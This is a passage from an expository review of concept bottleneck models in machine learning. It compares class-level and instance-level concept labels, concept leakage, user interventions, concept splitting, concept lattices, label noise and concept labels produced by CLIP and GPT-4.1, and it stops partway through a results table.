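Bird concepts are often correlated because neighbouring parts tend to share a colour. Heidemann and colleagues found 119 pairs of concepts in CUB with a correlation above 0.6. Blue foreheads and blue crowns were among the most strongly correlated pairs, as were yellow bellies and yellow breasts. On such pairs, models trained on class-level labels were less accurate for birds that had only one of the two features. In one photograph, the scores for three beak concepts stayed high after the researchers removed the beak, and two stayed high even without the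 head.

Raman and colleagues prove how well a model can do with such substitutes. Suppose it already predicts several concepts perfectly, and *s* of them provide clues about another concept, such as "striped tail". Each clue occurs in at least a share β of the images and is right with a probability of at least 1 − α. A model can then predict "striped tail" without using the tail, with an error of at most

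α + (1 − β)ˢ.

With ten clues that each occur in 30% of images and are right 95% of the time, the error is at most 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 8%. The second term is the chance that no clue occurs, assuming the clues occur independently.

Class-level labels strengthen such clues because they remove every case in which a photograph shows a yellow belly but not the yellow breast. Instance-level labels restore these cases, but they can't add examples of birds with a yellow belly and a white breast. This is probably one reason they helped so little in the stricter location test.

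Heidemann and colleagues tried a remedy that needs no further labels. In training, they gave more weight to images that contained only one of the two correlated shapes. At a correlation of 0.94, this raised accuracy on the ball from 71.9% to 80.6%. The remedy works only if the data include such images and the labels identify them. A species table can identify them only if some species has one feature without the other.

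#### Chest x-rays

Furby and colleagues repeated their comparison on CheXpert, a collection of more than 220,000 chest x-rays with 13 findings as concepts. For the class-level version, they kept only x-rays with a common combination of findings. Models trained on this version produced nearly the same saliency map for every finding. Models trained on the full data with instance-level labels produced maps that differed clearly between findings, and several fell within the areas radiologists had outlined.

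The numerical results are less clear. On average, the outlined area contained no more than about 40% of the positive evidence for any finding. Instance-level labels did better on some findings, such as collapsed lung tissue, and class-level labels did better on others, such as cloudy areas in the lung. A model that uses the same region for every finding will do well on findings located in that region. The instance-level labels were also far from perfect, because software had extracted them from written reports and the researchers counted uncertain findings as present. The class-level version had fewer images and less variety, so this comparison, like the one using card pictures, can't isolate the effect of the labels.

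Furby and colleagues conclude that models use the right regions if the labels are accurate and the concepts occur in many different combinations. They recommend instance-level labels because these make both conditions easier to meet, but they don't consider such labels necessary.

### Faults that accurate labels do not prevent

Models trained on the knee x-rays, which have instance-level labels, can still put information into a concept score that doesn't belong there. Margeloiu and colleagues trained bottleneck models with only one of the ten knee concepts at a time. Predicting the severity grade from the true value of that concept gave an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts. A single score meant to describe a bone spur must have contained much of the diagnosis.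 Models trained sequentially or independently had errors between 0.56 and 0.79, close to what the concept itself allows, so the problem came from joint training rather than the labels.

A network's structure can also cause poor explanations, independently of the labels. In Raman and colleagues' worst-case test, which alters irrelevant parts of a picture to fool the network, deeper networks were easier to mislead, even though each image had accurate labels for its triangles and squares. This was still true when the researchers held constant either the number of weights or the area that each feature covers. Neither a penalty on large weights nor training on altered pictures removed the weakness without lowering accuracy.

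### What majority votes do to corrections

Class-level labels can also cause a user's accurate correction to make the model's prediction worse. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) describes the black tern, whose underparts are black in most CUB photographs and white in some. The majority vote labels all of them black, so the model learns to answer "black" even for a tern with white underparts, and this wrong answer leads it to the right species. A user who sees the white underparts and enters "white" can turn a correct species prediction into a wrong one. Her correction helps only if she enters the colour that most other black terns have.

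Shin and colleagues warn that class-level labels could lead to unfair results in a dataset of people. If most of the physicians in it were white, a majority vote would label every physician as white, and the model might recognise an Asian physician's occupation only by getting the person's race wrong.

Hidden features cause a related problem. In their simulated corrections on CUB, Koh and colleagues replaced a concept score only if the photograph showed the relevant part of the bird. Other researchers have set hidden concepts to zero. Shin and colleagues tested this on photographs for which the model had predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing, but the error rate rose to more than seven times its original value. In a last layer trained on class-level labels, a zero for "black wing" means that the bird doesn't have black wings, and there is no separate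 value for a hidden wing. It is therefore better to leave the scores of hidden concepts unchanged.

These problems don't appear in the usual intervention curves, because the corrections come from the table. When Shin and colleagues corrected every concept this way, the error on CUB fell to zero. On SkinCon, a set of expert-annotated skin photographs, about 29% of predictions were still wrong after every concept was corrected. The two datasets differ in many ways, and SkinCon's concepts may leave out much of what determines the diagnosis. But the zero error on CUB is partly due to labels that identify the species by design.

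Shin and colleagues also generated artificial data in which they could control how much concepts varied within a class. More variation raised the error both before and after corrections. Majority voting removes this variation from the labels, even though birds of the same class still differ.

### When class-level labels are good enough

The strongest practical argument for class-level labels is that they contain fewer annotation mistakes. If one worker confuses buff with white, a majority vote over dozens of photographs can cancel the mistake. A model trained on instance-level labels has to learn from every such mistake. Shin and colleagues consider CUB's original labels too noisy for good performance.

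Saralajew and colleagues, who tested each model on both kinds of label, found unexpected support for this. Standard bottlenecks trained on class-level labels matched the annotators' labels for individual test photographs 81.1% of the time, compared with 80.0% for those trained on the annotators' own labels. Someone who knew the species and looked up its class-level labels would have matched them about 82% of the time. Instance-level training therefore did not teach the models enough about individual photographs to beat a lookup, at least with about 24 training photographs per species, each labelled by one annotator. Its advantage was in where the models' evidence came from, which concept accuracy did not reflect.

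A class-level description can also be a good explanation in its own right if the reader understands it as a description of the class. In *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, Zhang, Barry and Brandao replace the last layer of a bottleneck model with one yes-or-no row *p* per class. The model learns these rows from its concept scores and chooses the class with the smallest distance

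*d* = Σⱼ |*ĉ*ⱼ − *p*ⱼ|.

If the guillemot's row were "black eye", "red legs" and no "striped belly", a photograph scoring 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 on these concepts would have a distance of 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.7, with "red legs" the poorest match. Zhang and colleagues argue that people also recognise categories by their typical features, and that a row is easier to understand than a table of weights. On CUB, their model identified 76.0% of the birds, almost the same as the 76.5% of an ordinary linear layer.

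Comparing the scores with the photograph is informative only if the scores reflect what is visible. A score based on the species alone would be close to 1 for a floating guillemot's hidden legs, so the user would see a perfect match instead of a missing feature.

The choice between class-level and instance-level labels matters less when nearly every image of a class shows the feature. Almost every photograph of an ox shows its horns, so a class-level table and an annotator would mostly give the same label. Class-level labels also work better if the classes that share the feature otherwise look different, because the network then can't rely on one general appearance for all of them.

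Traffic signs show that a model can learn concepts poorly even when they are visible in the photographs. All signs of one type have the same colours, shape and symbols, so a table listing these for each type describes almost every photograph correctly. Heidemann and colleagues trained a model on such a table for 43 types of German sign, then edited photographs that contained the digits 1 and 2. Erasing the 1 hardly changed the model's score for either digit, while erasing the 2 changed both. The two digits often occurred on the same signs, and labelling each photograph separately would only have repeated the table. More types of sign with a 1 but no 2 would have helped the model learn to tell the digits apart.

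## Can labels for broad concepts yield finer ones?

Labelling a bird's wing as light or dark is easier than choosing among 15 colours. If a model could infer the colours from only the "light" and "dark" labels, its explanations could be detailed without detailed labelling. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) presents a method for this called concept splitting. It extracts finer, unlabelled concepts from a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector.

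An adding task shows why the vectors in a concept embedding model might contain finer concepts than the labelled ones. Each picture shows two handwritten digits from 0 to 6, and the model has to give their sum. The only concept labels mark whether each digit is greater than 3. A standard bottleneck with these two concepts got 23% of the sums right, while a concept embedding model got 92%. Its vectors must therefore contain information about which digits are in the picture. This extra information is called leakage, and concept splitting tries to turn it into concepts that a user can read and correct.

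### Splitting a concept

Suppose people have labelled which kitchen pictures contain vegetables, but not which vegetables they contain. Hill and colleagues train a concept embedding model on these labels and record the "vegetables" vector for every training picture. They then split the vectors into two groups by whether the model gave "vegetables" a probability above one half.

Next, they train a sparse autoencoder on each group. This network learns a large dictionary of features and rebuilds each vector from just a few of them. Here the dictionary has 12,288 features, with an average of 32 active per vector. If a feature is active mainly for pictures with onions, it can serve as an "onions" label. Pictures that activate it count as having the new concept, and the rest as lacking it.

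The group without vegetables gets its own dictionary, because some finer concepts occur only when the broad one is absent. In the adding task, for example, "the digit is 2" can be found only in pictures where the concept "greater than 3" is absent.

Someone still has to work out what each feature means, for example by looking at the images that activate it most strongly. For ImageNet, Hill and colleagues automated the naming with CLIP, a vision-language model that represents images and words in the same form. They trained a linear classifier to recognise the new concept from CLIP's representations of images, applied it to the representations of 20,000 common English words, and chose the highest-scoring word.

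### How a correction spreads

Hill and colleagues then train a second model, the hierarchical concept embedding model, on the broad labels and the new ones together. For each finer concept *s* of a broad concept *j*, this model computes a vector *v*ⱼₛ and a probability *p*ⱼₛ. Together they form the vector for "*j* is present":

*v*ⱼ⁺ = Σₛ *p*ⱼₛ*v*ⱼₛ

The highest of these probabilities, *p*ⱼ⁺, is evidence for the broad concept, since a picture with onions contains vegetables. The highest probability among the finer concepts on the "absent" side, *p*ⱼ⁻, is evidence against it. The probability of the broad concept combines the two:

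*p*ⱼ = ½(*p*ⱼ⁺ + 1 − *p*ⱼ⁻)

If onions have a probability of 0.9, carrots 0.3, and the most likely concept on the absent side 0.2, "vegetables" has a probability of (0.9 + (1 − 0.2))/2 = 0.85. The rest works as in an ordinary concept embedding model.

The formula assumes that splitting has found every kind of vegetable. *p*ⱼ exceeds one half only if *p*ⱼ⁺ is larger than *p*ⱼ⁻. If splitting missed courgettes, the model can recognise a lone courgette as a vegetable only by wrongly assigning probability to onions or carrots.

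A user can correct either level. If she enters that vegetables are present, the last layer receives *v*ⱼ⁺, which still reflects the model's estimates for onions and carrots. Entering that there are no onions sets their probability to 0. Entering that there are onions sets it to 1, marks "vegetables" as present, and sets the probability of every other vegetable to 0. Setting the others to 0 makes sense for digits, because a 4 can't also be a 5. But in a kitchen with both onions and carrots, confirming the onions erases a correct detection of the carrots.

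### Checking the new concepts against held-back labels

To test the method, Hill and colleagues trained on broad labels and held back the finer ones. They measured how well a discovered concept matched a held-back label with ROC-AUC, the probability that a random picture with the concept gets a higher score than a random picture without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. As a control, they trained the same hierarchical model without any labels for finer concepts. They also made PseudoKitchens for these tests, a set of computer-generated kitchen pictures in which the task is to recognise a recipe from its ingredients.

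| Data | Labelled | To be found | Match | Match in control | Task accuracy before and after splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit pairs | Greater than 3 | Each digit | 0.93 | 0.86 | 92%, 92% |
| Artificial shapes | Polygon; light or dark | Each shape and colour | 0.93 | 0.88 | 89%, 87% |
| PseudoKitchens | Fruit, vegetables, pasta | Each ingredient | 0.88 | 0.75 | 66%, 65% |
| Animals with Attributes 2 | "Patterned", "weapons" and two others | Stripes, tusks and so on | 0.88 | 0.73 | 98%, 98% |
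| CUB | Light or dark, for each part | Each part's colour | 0.85 | 0.81 | 76%, 74% |

Splitting lowered accuracy only a little and improved the match on every dataset, though only slightly on the birds. Correcting the discovered concepts generally raised task accuracy, but correcting some of them had no effect or lowered it slightly. On CUB and PseudoKitchens, corrections helped more in the hierarchical model than in an ordinary concept embedding model with the same broad and finer concepts side by side. Without corrections, however, the ordinary model identified 79% of the birds, five percentage points more than the hierarchical one.

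Hill and colleagues used the held-back labels to choose features as well as to check the results. They paired each held-back concept with its best-matching feature, provided the match was above 0.7, and discarded all other features before training the hierarchical model. The scores come from separate test pictures, so lucky pairings can't explain them. But in a real project these labels would not exist, and a person would have to choose the features. The averages also leave out any held-back concept for which no feature matched well enough.

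The bird and animal results have a further weakness. The animal labels are assigned to whole classes, and the bird labels are the usual majority votes for each species, so a feature can match "blue crown" perfectly by detecting only the species. The results for digits, shapes and kitchens are better evidence because their labels describe individual pictures.

ImageNet has no finer labels that could be withheld to test the method, so Hill and colleagues asked 20 people, mostly students, colleagues, friends and family, to judge the discovered concepts. Participants said that the name of a discovered concept was an example of the broad concept in 60.6% of cases, and that the two were the same in another 7.3%. For random words, these two answers together came to 4.0%. When participants saw an image that the method had labelled with a discovered concept, they agreed with the label 54.8% of the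 time and rejected it 38.7%. The names and labels are far better than chance, but an explanation that used them would often be wrong.

### Adding a third level

A month later, *Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) extended the method to hierarchies such as fruit, apple and red apple. Its new autoencoder has 4,096 features, each with its own dictionary of 512 finer features. A finer feature can contribute only when its parent is active, so "red apple" can't appear without "apple".

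The matching model nests concepts in the same way. It avoids the problem with the missing courgette by computing the probability of "fruit" directly from the two "fruit" vectors instead of taking the highest probability among the fruits. Corrections still spread upwards, so confirming "red apple" also confirms "apple" and "fruit".

Hill and colleagues could check the third level on only one dataset, a new version of PseudoKitchens in which some recipes need a particular variety of apple, potato or pepper. The match was 0.80 for ingredients and 0.79 for varieties, and most of the held-back varieties had a matching feature in every run. The model recognised 58% of the recipes, compared with 59% for an ordinary concept embedding model. On CUB it identified 73% of the birds, one percentage point less than the two-level model.

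Corrections were less reliable. Correcting some of the discovered concepts lowered accuracy, particularly on the kitchens, so a user can make a prediction worse by entering a true fact about the picture. Hill and colleagues suspect that errors or biases in the discovered labels are the cause.

### Getting more out of an attribute-class table

Class-level labels also contain both broad and fine distinctions. For example, "furry" describes more animals than "furry and feline" does. *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning* (Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) uses these distinctions to train earlier parts of a network on broad concepts and later parts on finer ones. The method doesn't discover new concepts, but it needs only the class-level labels.

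Take a table of three animals and three concepts:

| | Furry | Feline | Domestic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tiger | Yes | Yes | No |

A lattice arranges the table into nodes, each of which pairs a set of animals with a set of concepts. The concepts must be all those that the animals share, and the animals must be all those that have the concepts. The dog and the cat share "furry" and "domestic", and no other animal has both, so they form a node. The dog alone does not, because the cat has both of its concepts too. The whole lattice has four nodes:

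| Level | Animals | Shared concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Dog, cat, tiger | Furry |
| Middle | Dog, cat | Furry, domestic |
| Middle | Cat, tiger | Furry, feline |
| Bottom | Cat | Furry, feline, domestic |

Each level provides two training targets: the list of concepts in its nodes, and a group of classes containing every animal that shares a node with the correct one. At the middle level, the group for a tiger photograph is cat and tiger, while the group for a cat photograph is all three animals, because the cat belongs to both nodes.

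To match levels to parts of the network, Vemuri and colleagues cluster the training images by their features at the end of each block of layers and count how many classes an average cluster contains. A block whose clusters mix many classes gets a level whose nodes contain many classes. At each chosen block, the network predicts that level's concepts, and from these a score for every class. The earlier block's scores then restrict the later ones:

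refined score = score at this block × σ(score at the previous chosen block)

Here σ converts a score into a number between 0 and 1. If the earlier block has ruled out whales, σ is close to 0 for "whale", leaving the later block to distinguish among the remaining animals.

The full table for Animals with Attributes 2 gives a lattice of 64,315 nodes in 26 levels, which took 37 seconds to compute. The main results use only two levels. The network identified 92.1% of the animals, compared with 90.4% for a standard bottleneck and 93.1% for a concept embedding model. On CIFAR-100 it reached 79.5%, about three percentage points above the standard bottleneck. A simpler version with all the concept layers at the end of the network did better on CIFAR-100 (82.4%) but worse on the animals (88.3%), so spreading the concepts through the network doesn't always improve accuracy.

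Vemuri and colleagues also compared the lattice with a hierarchy that the language model GPT-4 generated from the same table. Accuracy was about the same. They then switched off 1% of the concepts. On 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 60.6% with the lattice but only from 91.5% to 89.2% with GPT-4's hierarchy. They interpret this as a sign that the model with GPT-4's hierarchy leaks more. But a drop shows only that the model relied on those scores, and a model can rely on a score that leaks, as the crow and raven model did with its "black wing" score.

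The lattice does suggest a sensible way to correct concepts. If a model mistakes a dog for an elephant, a general concept is probably wrong, whereas mistaking a dog for a cat calls for a more specific correction. On the ImageNet classes, correcting concepts at the block where the right class had dropped out worked better than correcting only the last block. But Vemuri and colleagues found that block using the true class, which a real user wouldn't know.

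None of these tests checks grounding, and the lattice adds no information about what individual photographs show.

### Whole image first, patches second

A model that recognises an elephant may report tusks and wrinkled skin even if neither is visible. *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* (Panousis, Ienco and Marcos, 2023) tries to prevent this by judging broad concepts from the whole image and finer ones from small patches. CLIP measures how well the text for each concept matches the image or patch, so nobody has to label concepts in individual photographs.

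The model first decides which broad concepts are relevant to the image, setting a switch *z*ₕ to 1 or 0 for each. It then divides the image into 16 patches and treats each as a separate picture. Every finer concept *l* belonging to a broad concept *h* has its own switch *z*ₚₕₗ for each patch *p*, and it counts only if the broad switch is on too:

switch for concept *l* in patch *p* ∝ Σₕ *z*ₕ · *z*ₚₕₗ

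If "elephant" is off, the model excludes the phrases that describe elephants. It uses the remaining phrases to compute class scores for each patch, then takes the highest score for each class. It also makes a separate prediction from the broad concepts, and training uses both predictions.

On CUB, linking the levels raised the share of birds correctly identified from patches from 59.6% to 73.2%. Panousis and colleagues also compared the active concepts with CUB's labels, dividing the number of concepts in both lists by the number in at least one. Correctly leaving out the many absent concepts does not raise this score.

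| Model | Overlap with species labels | Overlap with the photograph's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image only | 17.2% | 9.5% |
| Patches only | 19.6% | 10.4% |
| Whole image, then patches | 32.5% | 17.6% |

Most of the improvement in overlap came from the link, and using patches added little. The broad concepts in these experiments were the class names, and the finer ones for CUB came from a summary of each species' attributes. The model can therefore recognise the species and then choose from its typical features, which is close to the shortcut the method was supposed to prevent. The overlap with the species labels is also nearly twice that with the photograph's own labels, although annotators' mistakes probably explain part of the difference.

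*Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) arranges the classes, rather than the concepts, in a decision tree with a few concepts at each fork. Each prediction relies mainly on the concepts along its path through the tree, but the tree doesn't produce finer concepts from broad labels.

### The work that remains

Hill and colleagues made the broad labels for the birds and animals by merging existing finer labels, so these experiments saved no labelling work. In a new project, the saving would depend on the data. For the animals, replacing 15 finer concepts with four broad ones cuts the table from 4,250 entries to 3,700, which would save about nine minutes at one second per entry. For PseudoKitchens, the list shrinks from 29 concepts to 20. If people had to label the 10,000 training pictures, they would make 90,000 fewer judgements and save 25 hours at the same rate.

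Labelling each part of a bird as light or dark, instead of by specific colour, reduces the possible labels per part from as many as 15 to two. This saves less work than the reduction suggests, because an annotator who picks one colour from a list answers one question per part either way. Each photograph still has 16 colour questions, though each is easier to answer.

However, someone has to find the useful features in the dictionary. Looking at 16 example pictures for each of 12,288 features, at one second per picture, would take 55 hours for a single group of vectors. Labelling the wing colour in every CUB photograph by hand would take about ten hours at three seconds each. The 55 hours are an upper limit, since many features may rarely be active and a reviewer could start with the most common ones. Even so, direct labelling may well be faster for a dataset as small as CUB.

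The comparison is more favourable for large collections, because the dictionary stays the same size however many images there are. ImageNet has over a million training images, and Hill and colleagues got its 55 broad concepts, such as "tool" and "vehicle", without extra labelling from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. The remaining work would be to select features, correct their names and check a sample of the labels, since participants in the user study rejected more than a third of them.

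## Can fewer labels, or labels made by other models, replace full hand labelling?

Most cheap ways of labelling introduce mistakes, so it matters how many mistakes a model can learn from before its predictions and explanations suffer.

### How many wrong labels a model can take

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of wrong labels in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*. They flipped each yes-or-no concept label in the CUB and Animals with Attributes 2 training data with a fixed probability, then trained a standard concept bottleneck model on the result.

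| Labels flipped | Bird species accuracy | Bird concept accuracy | Species accuracy after correcting every concept | Animal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 86% |
| 10% | 58% | – | 98.4% | – |
| 20% | 50% | 91.6% | 95.7% | 82% |
| 30% | 23% | – | 89.4% | 77% |
| 40% | 4% | 85.4% | 53.1% | 42% |

With 40% of the labels flipped, the bird model was nearly useless, and its accuracy did not return to 74% even when a user corrected all 112 concepts. Models trained on noisy labels were also less robust to wrong corrections from users. Flipping only the concept labels lowered accuracy almost as much as flipping both concept and class labels, so wrong class labels did far less harm than wrong concept labels.

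Concept accuracy understates the damage from noisy labels. Only 20% of CUB's concept labels are "present", according to *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), so a model that always answered "absent" would be 80% accurate. The model trained on clean labels beat that baseline by 16.5 percentage points, while the one trained with 40% noise beat it by 5.4.

Park and colleagues call a concept susceptible if its accuracy falls by more than the average. About 23% of concepts were susceptible, and at 40% noise the model was right about them 39.6% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the rest. The susceptible concepts were also the ones that mattered most, since in 189 of the 200 species the five concepts with the largest weights were all susceptible.

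Park and colleagues suspect that these concepts are more ambiguous and that noise obscures the rare ones. An example supports the second reason. Suppose 240 of 4,800 training photographs show a crest. Flipping 40% of the labels leaves 144 correct "present" labels and adds 1,824 false ones, so only 7% of the photographs labelled "crest" show one. A model trained on such labels may well learn to answer "absent" too often. Its errors would then fall on the features a species has, which would explain why the share of susceptible concepts is so close to the share of "present" labels.

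Because this kind of noise is random, it is easy to repair when birds of the same species share their labels. CUB has about 30 training photographs per species. If 20% of the labels are wrong at random, a majority vote over those photographs leaves fewer than one table entry in 1,000 wrong. At 40% noise, it leaves about one in nine wrong.

Every photograph of a species would share a mistake in a species table written by hand, so voting could not remove it. The mistake might not lower accuracy at all, just as Aysel's network classified animals as well with a shuffled table as with the true one. Random mistakes in concept labels strongly affect species accuracy, but consistent ones hardly affect it.

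#### What the remedies recovered

Park and colleagues tried one remedy during training and one during use. The first, sharpness-aware minimisation, looks for weights *w* at which the loss stays low even after the worst small change ε to them:

minimise over *w* the maximum of loss(*w* + ε), for all ε no longer than ρ

On the bird dataset, this raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 54.2% at 20% noise and from 4.0% to 5.0% at 40%. It also raised accuracy from 74.3% to 79.0% with clean labels, so on this dataset it seems to improve training in general rather than correct for noise specifically. On the animal dataset, it helped more with noisy labels (3.4 points at 20% noise, 4.7 at 40%) than with clean ones (1.3 points).

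The second remedy is to have a user correct the concepts about which the model is least certain. At 20% noise, correcting five such concepts per photograph raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 71.2%, and correcting ten raised it to 82.0%. Correcting ten randomly chosen concepts raised it to only 62.1%. At 40% noise, ten corrections combined with the better training gave an accuracy of 12.4%. As with any intervention, the user has to repeat the corrections for every new photograph.

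### Labelling only some of the images

Researchers can pay for fewer good labels instead of accepting worse ones. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) describes models trained with concept labels and outlined regions on only 5% to 50% of the training images, and just a class label on the rest. On CUB, 5% was 200 photographs.

Class accuracy stayed within 1.6 percentage points of full labelling, while the concept prediction score rose with the labelled share. Judged by class accuracy alone, 95% of the concept labels would have seemed unnecessary. Class labels can train the network to tell species apart, but not to recognise concepts such as "striped belly".

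Semi-supervised learning is meant to get some of that information from the unlabelled images. *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes the usual techniques. In pseudo-labelling, a model trained on the labelled images predicts labels for the others and is then trained on its most confident predictions as if they were human labels. Other techniques train the model to give the same output when the image or the model itself is slightly altered.

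Both work best when the model's early mistakes are random. If the model has learned to infer a yellow breast from a yellow belly, it will confidently label every yellow-bellied bird as yellow-breasted and then train on those labels. This is a danger on CUB because bird concepts are often correlated.

### Having other models write and score the concepts

Concept-based models can also be built without human concept labels. Later models of this kind follow two from 2022 and 2023: Yang and colleagues' *Language in a Bottle* model (LaBo) and Oikarinen and colleagues' label-free model. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) describe the steps these models share.

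A language model first generates the concepts. It is given the class names and asked which visible features would help to recognise each class. For a pigeon guillemot, it might list "red legs", "white wing patch" and "lives near the sea".

A filter then removes unsuitable phrases. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) gives exact rules for a set of chest images. The rules discard phrases that are longer than 50 characters, too similar to a class name or another phrase (a cosine similarity above 0.9), or a poor match for every training image (a highest similarity below 0.2). Without the second rule, the list could include phrases that reveal the class, such as "guillemot-like body". Filters still let some poor phrases through. De Santis and colleagues found that language models' lists for skin lesions included "warm to the touch", which a photograph cannot show.

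Next, a vision-language model, usually CLIP, scores each remaining phrase on each image. CLIP's score is the cosine similarity between the list of numbers it produces for the image and the list it produces for the phrase.

LaBo uses these scores directly as its concept scores, so it has to run CLIP on every new image. The label-free model trains a separate image network to reproduce them and doesn't need CLIP afterwards. In both models, a linear layer then learns to predict the class from the scores, as in a post-hoc concept bottleneck model. In the label-free model, most of this layer's weights are zero.

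#### Per class or per image?

Labels produced this way combine class-level and instance-level labelling. The language model writes its phrases once per class, like the rows of an attribute-class table, without seeing any of the photographs. CLIP then scores each image, as an annotator of instance-level labels would, so two guillemots can get different scores for "red legs". But CLIP compares the phrase with the whole picture. It may match "red legs" to a floating guillemot whose legs are under water, because descriptions of guillemots on the internet tend to mention their legs. The scores for individual images can therefore contain the same mistakes as class-level labels.

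Some methods combine the two levels deliberately. In the model of Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, an image gets the label "present" for a concept only if both of these hold:

- its class has the concept on its list
- its similarity score for the concept is above 0.20

The floating guillemot now loses its "red legs" label if CLIP gives the phrase a low score. But a bird of another species with visible red legs is labelled as lacking them if the list for its species doesn't mention them. Zhao and colleagues reduce this problem by merging phrases that respond to almost the same images and assigning each merged phrase to every class that had one of the originals.

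Restricting concepts to certain classes can also cause leakage. If only guillemots can have "white wing patch", learning that concept is almost the same as learning to recognise a guillemot. De Santis and colleagues demonstrated this with VLG-CBM, whose object detector by default looks for each phrase only in images of the classes that phrase belongs to. They replaced all the model's concepts with nonsense phrases such as "bird pizza". It still came close to the accuracy of an ordinary network on CUB, using only one or two phrases per prediction. When they had the detector look for every phrase in every photograph, accuracy dropped substantially.

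It is a mistake to treat a concept as absent because nobody looked for it. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a human check of 453 image-concept pairs. The checkers agreed with 90.7% of the detector's "present" labels. They also examined concepts that the detector had never looked for in an image but that the trained model had scored highly, and found 72.9% of them present. The high scores made these concepts the most likely to be present, so the share among all concepts the detector didn't look for must be much lower. Still, leaving such labels out of the loss is safer than entering them as "absent".

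### Machine labels compared with expert labels

In their 2025 comparison, Debole and colleagues gave all the models the experts' list of concepts, so a poor list could not explain the results. They used the CUB, CelebA and Shapes3d datasets. The CelebA task was to predict a celebrity's gender from 39 other traits, and the Shapes3d task was to spot a red pill-shaped object in computer-generated rooms.

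Debole and colleagues first compared the machine labels with the human ones. Precision is the share of the labels a labeller assigns that are right, and recall is the share of true cases it finds. CLIP had a precision of 0.53 on the birds, 0.58 on the celebrities and 0.32 on the rooms, and its recall was similar. The rooms contain only simple shapes and colours, but the researchers think CLIP may have done worse on them because they look unlike the photographs such models learn from.

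The object detector that VLG-CBM uses did much better on the birds, with a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90, but its precision was only 0.56 on the celebrities and 0.18 on the rooms. The bird figures may overstate its accuracy. If the detector looked only for concepts that the species table already listed, as VLG-CBM does by default, nearly everything it reported would count as correct against that table.

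*Concepts Worth Having*, a later paper from the same group, scores the trained models with ROC-AUC, where random guessing gives 0.5. The table lists the task F1 score first, then the concept ROC-AUC.

| Data | Expert labels | LaBo | Label-free model | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.76, 0.72 | 0.96, 0.72 | 0.49, 0.68 |
| CelebA | 0.96, 0.93 | 0.98, 0.66 | 0.99, 0.68 | 0.98, 0.62 |
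| CUB | 0.69, 0.97 | 0.27, 0.66 | 0.67, 0.45 | 0.60, 0.91 |

On CelebA, all three machine-labelled models did better at the task than the model trained on expert labels, although their concepts were far worse. On CUB, the label-free model identified species almost as well as the expert-labelled one, but its concept scores were no better than guesses. Its explanation for a correct answer might list "hooked beak", but a reader would have no reason to believe the bird has one.

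Debole and colleagues also looked for leakage in 2025. They trained one classifier on the predicted scores of the concepts least related to the class, and another on the true labels of the same concepts. They then added further concepts in order of relevance and averaged the first classifier's lead over the second. On a scale from 0 to 1, leakage on CelebA was 0.92 for VLG-CBM, 0.53 for the label-free model and 0.41 for the model with expert labels, so expert labels reduced leakage there but didn't prevent it.

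#### A more recent labeller

The vision-language models in that comparison were already small or old in 2025. De Santis and colleagues tested a stronger one, GPT-4.1, against the human labels in CUB. They had it judge 25 photographs for each of 293 attributes.

| How GPT-4.1 judged the photographs | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| 25 at once, from the attribute's name alone | 65.9% |
| 25 at once, with 25 example pictures | 69.5% |
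| One at a time, with 25 example pictures | 74.0% |

In a separate run with some misleading example pictures, it wrongly reported a feature in about 20% of ordinary photographs that lacked that feature. If that rate also holds for the second row, it must have missed more than 30% of the features that people had marked, because otherwise there would have been fewer disagreements in total.

We can't tell how many of the disagreements were GPT-4.1's mistakes, because the human labels are noisy too. GPT-4.1 agreed with them about as often as pairs of crowdworkers agreed with each other in the study by Yang and colleagues, so it may be about as good as one crowdworker. Current models may do better than GPT-4.1, which dates from 2025. Testing this would require photographs labelled by several careful people, because a model's agreement with noisy labels can't rise much above the quality of those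 labels.

Its labels cost about $0.14 per 1,000, compared with roughly $10 for human judgements at one cent each. Judging the photographs one at a time takes 25 times as many requests, which De Santis and colleagues estimate would raise the cost for ImageNet from $370 to $9,250.

### Spending a small human budget well

In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole and colleagues have an expert label a few images, then spread those labels to the rest. A pretrained image network, either CLIP or DINO, turns each photograph into a list of numbers *z*, called its embedding. Photographs that the network treats as similar have embeddings close together, even if CLIP would match a particular phrase to them incorrectly.

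For each concept, a Gaussian process then predicts the label of a new photograph from the labelled photographs near it. It measures the similarity of photographs *a* and *b* as

*K*(*a*, *b*) = α² exp( −‖*z*ₐ − *z*_b‖² / 2ρ² ),

where α and ρ are learned from the data. At a distance of ρ, the similarity is 61% of its maximum, and at 3ρ it is about 1%. If a new photograph lies far from every labelled one, the process returns an uncertain prediction instead of a confident guess. A linear layer learns to predict the class from these concept scores, using the class labels of all the training images.

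The experiments began with 40 fully labelled images and added 60 in each of five rounds, for a total of 340. The images were chosen at random, but in the later rounds the method chose which concepts to label, starting with those it was least certain about, an approach called active learning. The table gives the ROC-AUC of the concepts, with the new method using DINO.

| Data | Share of images labelled | Best model with machine labels only | Standard bottleneck, 340 images | New method, 340 images | Standard bottleneck, all images |
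|---|---|---|---|---|---|
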